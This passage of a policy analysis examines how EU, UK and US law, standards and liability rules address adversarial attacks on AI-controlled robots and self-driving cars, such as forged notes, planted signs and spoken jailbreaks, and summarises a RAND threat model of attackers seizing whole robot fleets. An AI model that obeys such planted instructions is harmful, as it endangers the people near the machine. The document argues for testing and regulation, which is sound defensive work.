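The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions. It requires a machine's control system to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a hazard. On a natural reading, this includes using a note to make a robot swing its arm at someone. Machines whose behaviour evolves must also stay within their defined task and movement space.

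The weakness is that makers can usually assess their own machines. EUbusiness reports that only six categories need third-party certification, two of which cover machine learning that performs a safety function. A humanoid that plans chores with a language model and avoids people with a conventional safety layer may belong to neither. Keeping the safety layer separate from the AI model is good engineering, but it may exempt the maker from an outside check of the model.

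The regulation excludes some household appliances that other EU rules cover. The maker of a humanoid that does housework and is sold only for homes could argue that its product is one of them.

The AI Act has the most relevant wording. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. Makers must also test these systems before sale, against metrics and thresholds they set in advance. Together, these rules come close to requiring the adversarial tests described earlier, but they don't specify which attacks to try.

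Robots won't face these requirements for some time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028. It also removed machinery from most of the AI Act. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same date. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German occupational safety body KAN, notes that lawmakers received the machinery change at short notice and argued over it at length. Vehicle law must similarly take the AI Act's requirements into account for cars.

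The move benefits companies by sparing them from complying with two overlapping laws. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Machinery Regulation becomes the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. But that leaves the status of an ordinary planner uncertain. Under the new law, AI meant only for convenience or automation has no safety function, and a maker could describe a housework planner that way. The definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure or malfunction endangers people. If a planner reads a forged note correctly and follows it, lawyers could argue over whether it has malfunctioned.

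Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, AI in a product counts as high-risk only if product law also requires a third-party assessment. If a manufacturer may certify its humanoid itself, the robot would therefore avoid the Act's requirements for high-risk AI too.

The AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to do adversarial testing, and some robots use such models as planners. This testing can find many weaknesses, but developers don't have to connect the model to a robot, so they could miss a harmless-looking series of movements that makes a robot dog carry out an attack.

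The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products, including robots but not cars approved under EU vehicle rules. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. From 11 December 2027, they must also protect products against unauthorised access and provide security updates. Shared Bluetooth keys like those in Unitree's robots would be very hard to justify under these requirements. A regulator might count prompt injection as a vulnerability under the Act's broad definition, but makers can assess most products themselves.

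### Standards written for factories

ISO 10218:2025, the revised standard for industrial robots, adds cybersecurity requirements where a security flaw could affect safety. It isn't designed for a robot that moves around a home and takes spoken orders from anyone. ISO 25785-1 will address machines that fall over when they lose power, including many humanoids, but like ISO 10218, the draft concerns industrial robots. A company could follow it to make a humanoid stop without falling, yet never find out whether a written note can make the robot pick up a knife.

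The World Economic Forum counts more than 30 safety and cybersecurity standards that apply to AI in physical machines, most of them designed for predictable systems. It wants regulators to coordinate these standards and make resistance to adversarial attacks a basic requirement. Coordination alone wouldn't be enough, because standards that all leave out planted signs would still leave them out when combined.

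### Is the law unprepared?

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, explicitly mentions malicious attempts by third parties, and its AI Act mentions inputs designed to make a model err. Neither requirement yet applied to robots in June 2026, when Barez described how researchers had tricked robots into dangerous plans and wrote that laws in the UK, US and EU "appear completely unprepared for such eventualities". For the EU, this claim was close to the truth about the law in force, but too strong given the requirements already adopted.

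No US federal rule requires anyone to test a household humanoid against manipulation before sale. The UK goes somewhat further by banning universal default passwords on connected consumer products, which helps against ordinary hacking but not against a spoken jailbreak.

Barez also asks who is to blame if a robot injures someone: the user who gave the order, the company that built the body or the one that trained the model. Barez worries that until regulators decide, companies will put fast sales ahead of careful engineering.

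The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person can claim compensation from the robot's maker and the supplier of a defective component, which could include the AI model. The maker can't reduce what it owes the victim merely because an attacker contributed to the harm. A court would still have to decide whether a robot that obeyed a forged note was defective. If the maker never tested for a known attack, that would probably help the victim's case.

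In Britain, a self-driving car's insurer must pay the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Britain has no similar system for humanoids. In the US, who pays depends mainly on state law. Courts haven't yet applied that law to such cases, a point Barez makes about existing liability law in general.

### What RAND recommends for robots with frontier AI

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that an attacker could take over many robots at once, a much larger danger than one robot obeying one note. The attacker might perhaps use artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). For example, vehicles could block roads while drones and other robots attacked fuel tanks. No such attack has happened, but taking over many robots at once is plausible because robots in a fleet share flaws.

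They recommend designing robots for safety from the start, favouring specialised machines, setting mandatory security levels and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. As with least privilege in software, a robot should have only the strength, sensors and computing power its job requires, and its maker should have to justify each addition. This would protect against both planted signs and hacked networks, because a robot without hands can't pick up a knife, whichever attack is used.

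They also list example policies for governments to consider:

- ban AGI from the software that controls mobile robots
- block wireless signals except from authorised controllers
- install software updates only at authorised, wired charging stations
- make robots respond to radio signals that keep them away from people or sensitive sites

Some of these measures would create new problems. Allowing updates only by cable would make them harder to forge but could delay an urgent repair. An attacker who could imitate the keep-away signal could stop robots from working. Blocking unauthorised wireless signals would not prevent attacks through a camera, which has to accept light from everywhere.

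Vermeer and colleagues see few if any restrictions that would reduce the risk without economic harm, and they expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. They acknowledge that inspectors would struggle to check large numbers of machines, and that companies could meet the wording of a ban while avoiding its purpose. They still want governments to set up dedicated institutions now, because designs will be harder to change once robots are widespread. They offer aviation regulators as an imperfect model for these institutions, whose work would include developing ways to test robots, especially foreign ones.

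### Should the law require independent testing?

In comments to NHTSA on the draft UN rules, Consumer Reports (2026), an independent US consumer organisation, argues that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a paperwork exercise in which the maker alone decides whether its car is safe enough. The assessors could come from NHTSA or from outside expert bodies. Consumer Reports also wants companies to report miles driven and any use of remote assistance, because crash counts mean little without that information.

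In a December 2024 survey, 68% of US adults wanted stricter safety standards for self-driving cars than for ordinary ones. The survey measured public support for stricter rules, not whether independent testing would prevent injuries.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers and their suppliers, supports adopting the UN rules but opposes requiring outside approval before cars are sold in the US. It says no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft expects. Qualified reviewers could be scarce, and the draft sets no deadline for a decision and no way to appeal. The Alliance also worries about trade secrets and who is responsible if a reviewer approves a car that later proves unsafe. It would prefer audits and enforcement after sale, and would let a company's own staff do any independent review if they are separate from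 the product team.

Its argument about delay deserves to be taken seriously, because Waymo's record implies about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had. If a review postponed 50 million miles of equally safe driving and people drove those miles instead, there would be about 150 more injury crashes. But this applies only to cars as safe as Waymo's, and it is hard to know whether a new system is that safe without evidence. The argument is much weaker for household humanoids, because nobody has shown that they prevent injuries by taking over people's chores.

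The objections about capacity and secrecy are also weaker for adversarial testing than for a full review of the safety case. Someone can test a finished car by showing it misleading signs, without seeing its source code or supplier contracts. In many countries, authorities already test cars under Regulation 155, and companies pay outsiders to attack digital agents.

The Alliance's best objection is that a duty to test every "reasonably foreseeable" situation has no clear end. US law requires vehicle standards to be objective, so that a maker can determine for itself whether a car complies. Signs are especially difficult because attackers can always invent new ones. A regulator could set a fixed list of 500 signs and a maximum failure rate, but if the list were public, a company could train its car to ignore those signs and leave it vulnerable to others. Keeping the list secret would prevent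 this, but the company then couldn't check its own compliance.

A safety rating could avoid this dilemma, because a car can go on sale whatever its rating. The Alliance itself suggests that NHTSA might assess automated cars through its New Car Assessment Program, which publishes star ratings. The agency could publish the method and some practice signs, then test each car with new signs. Buyers and robotaxi customers could see which cars did badly, and NHTSA could still order a recall if a test exposed a serious defect. Household humanoids have no equivalent programme, so a government would have to create one or leave the testing to makers and outside researchers.
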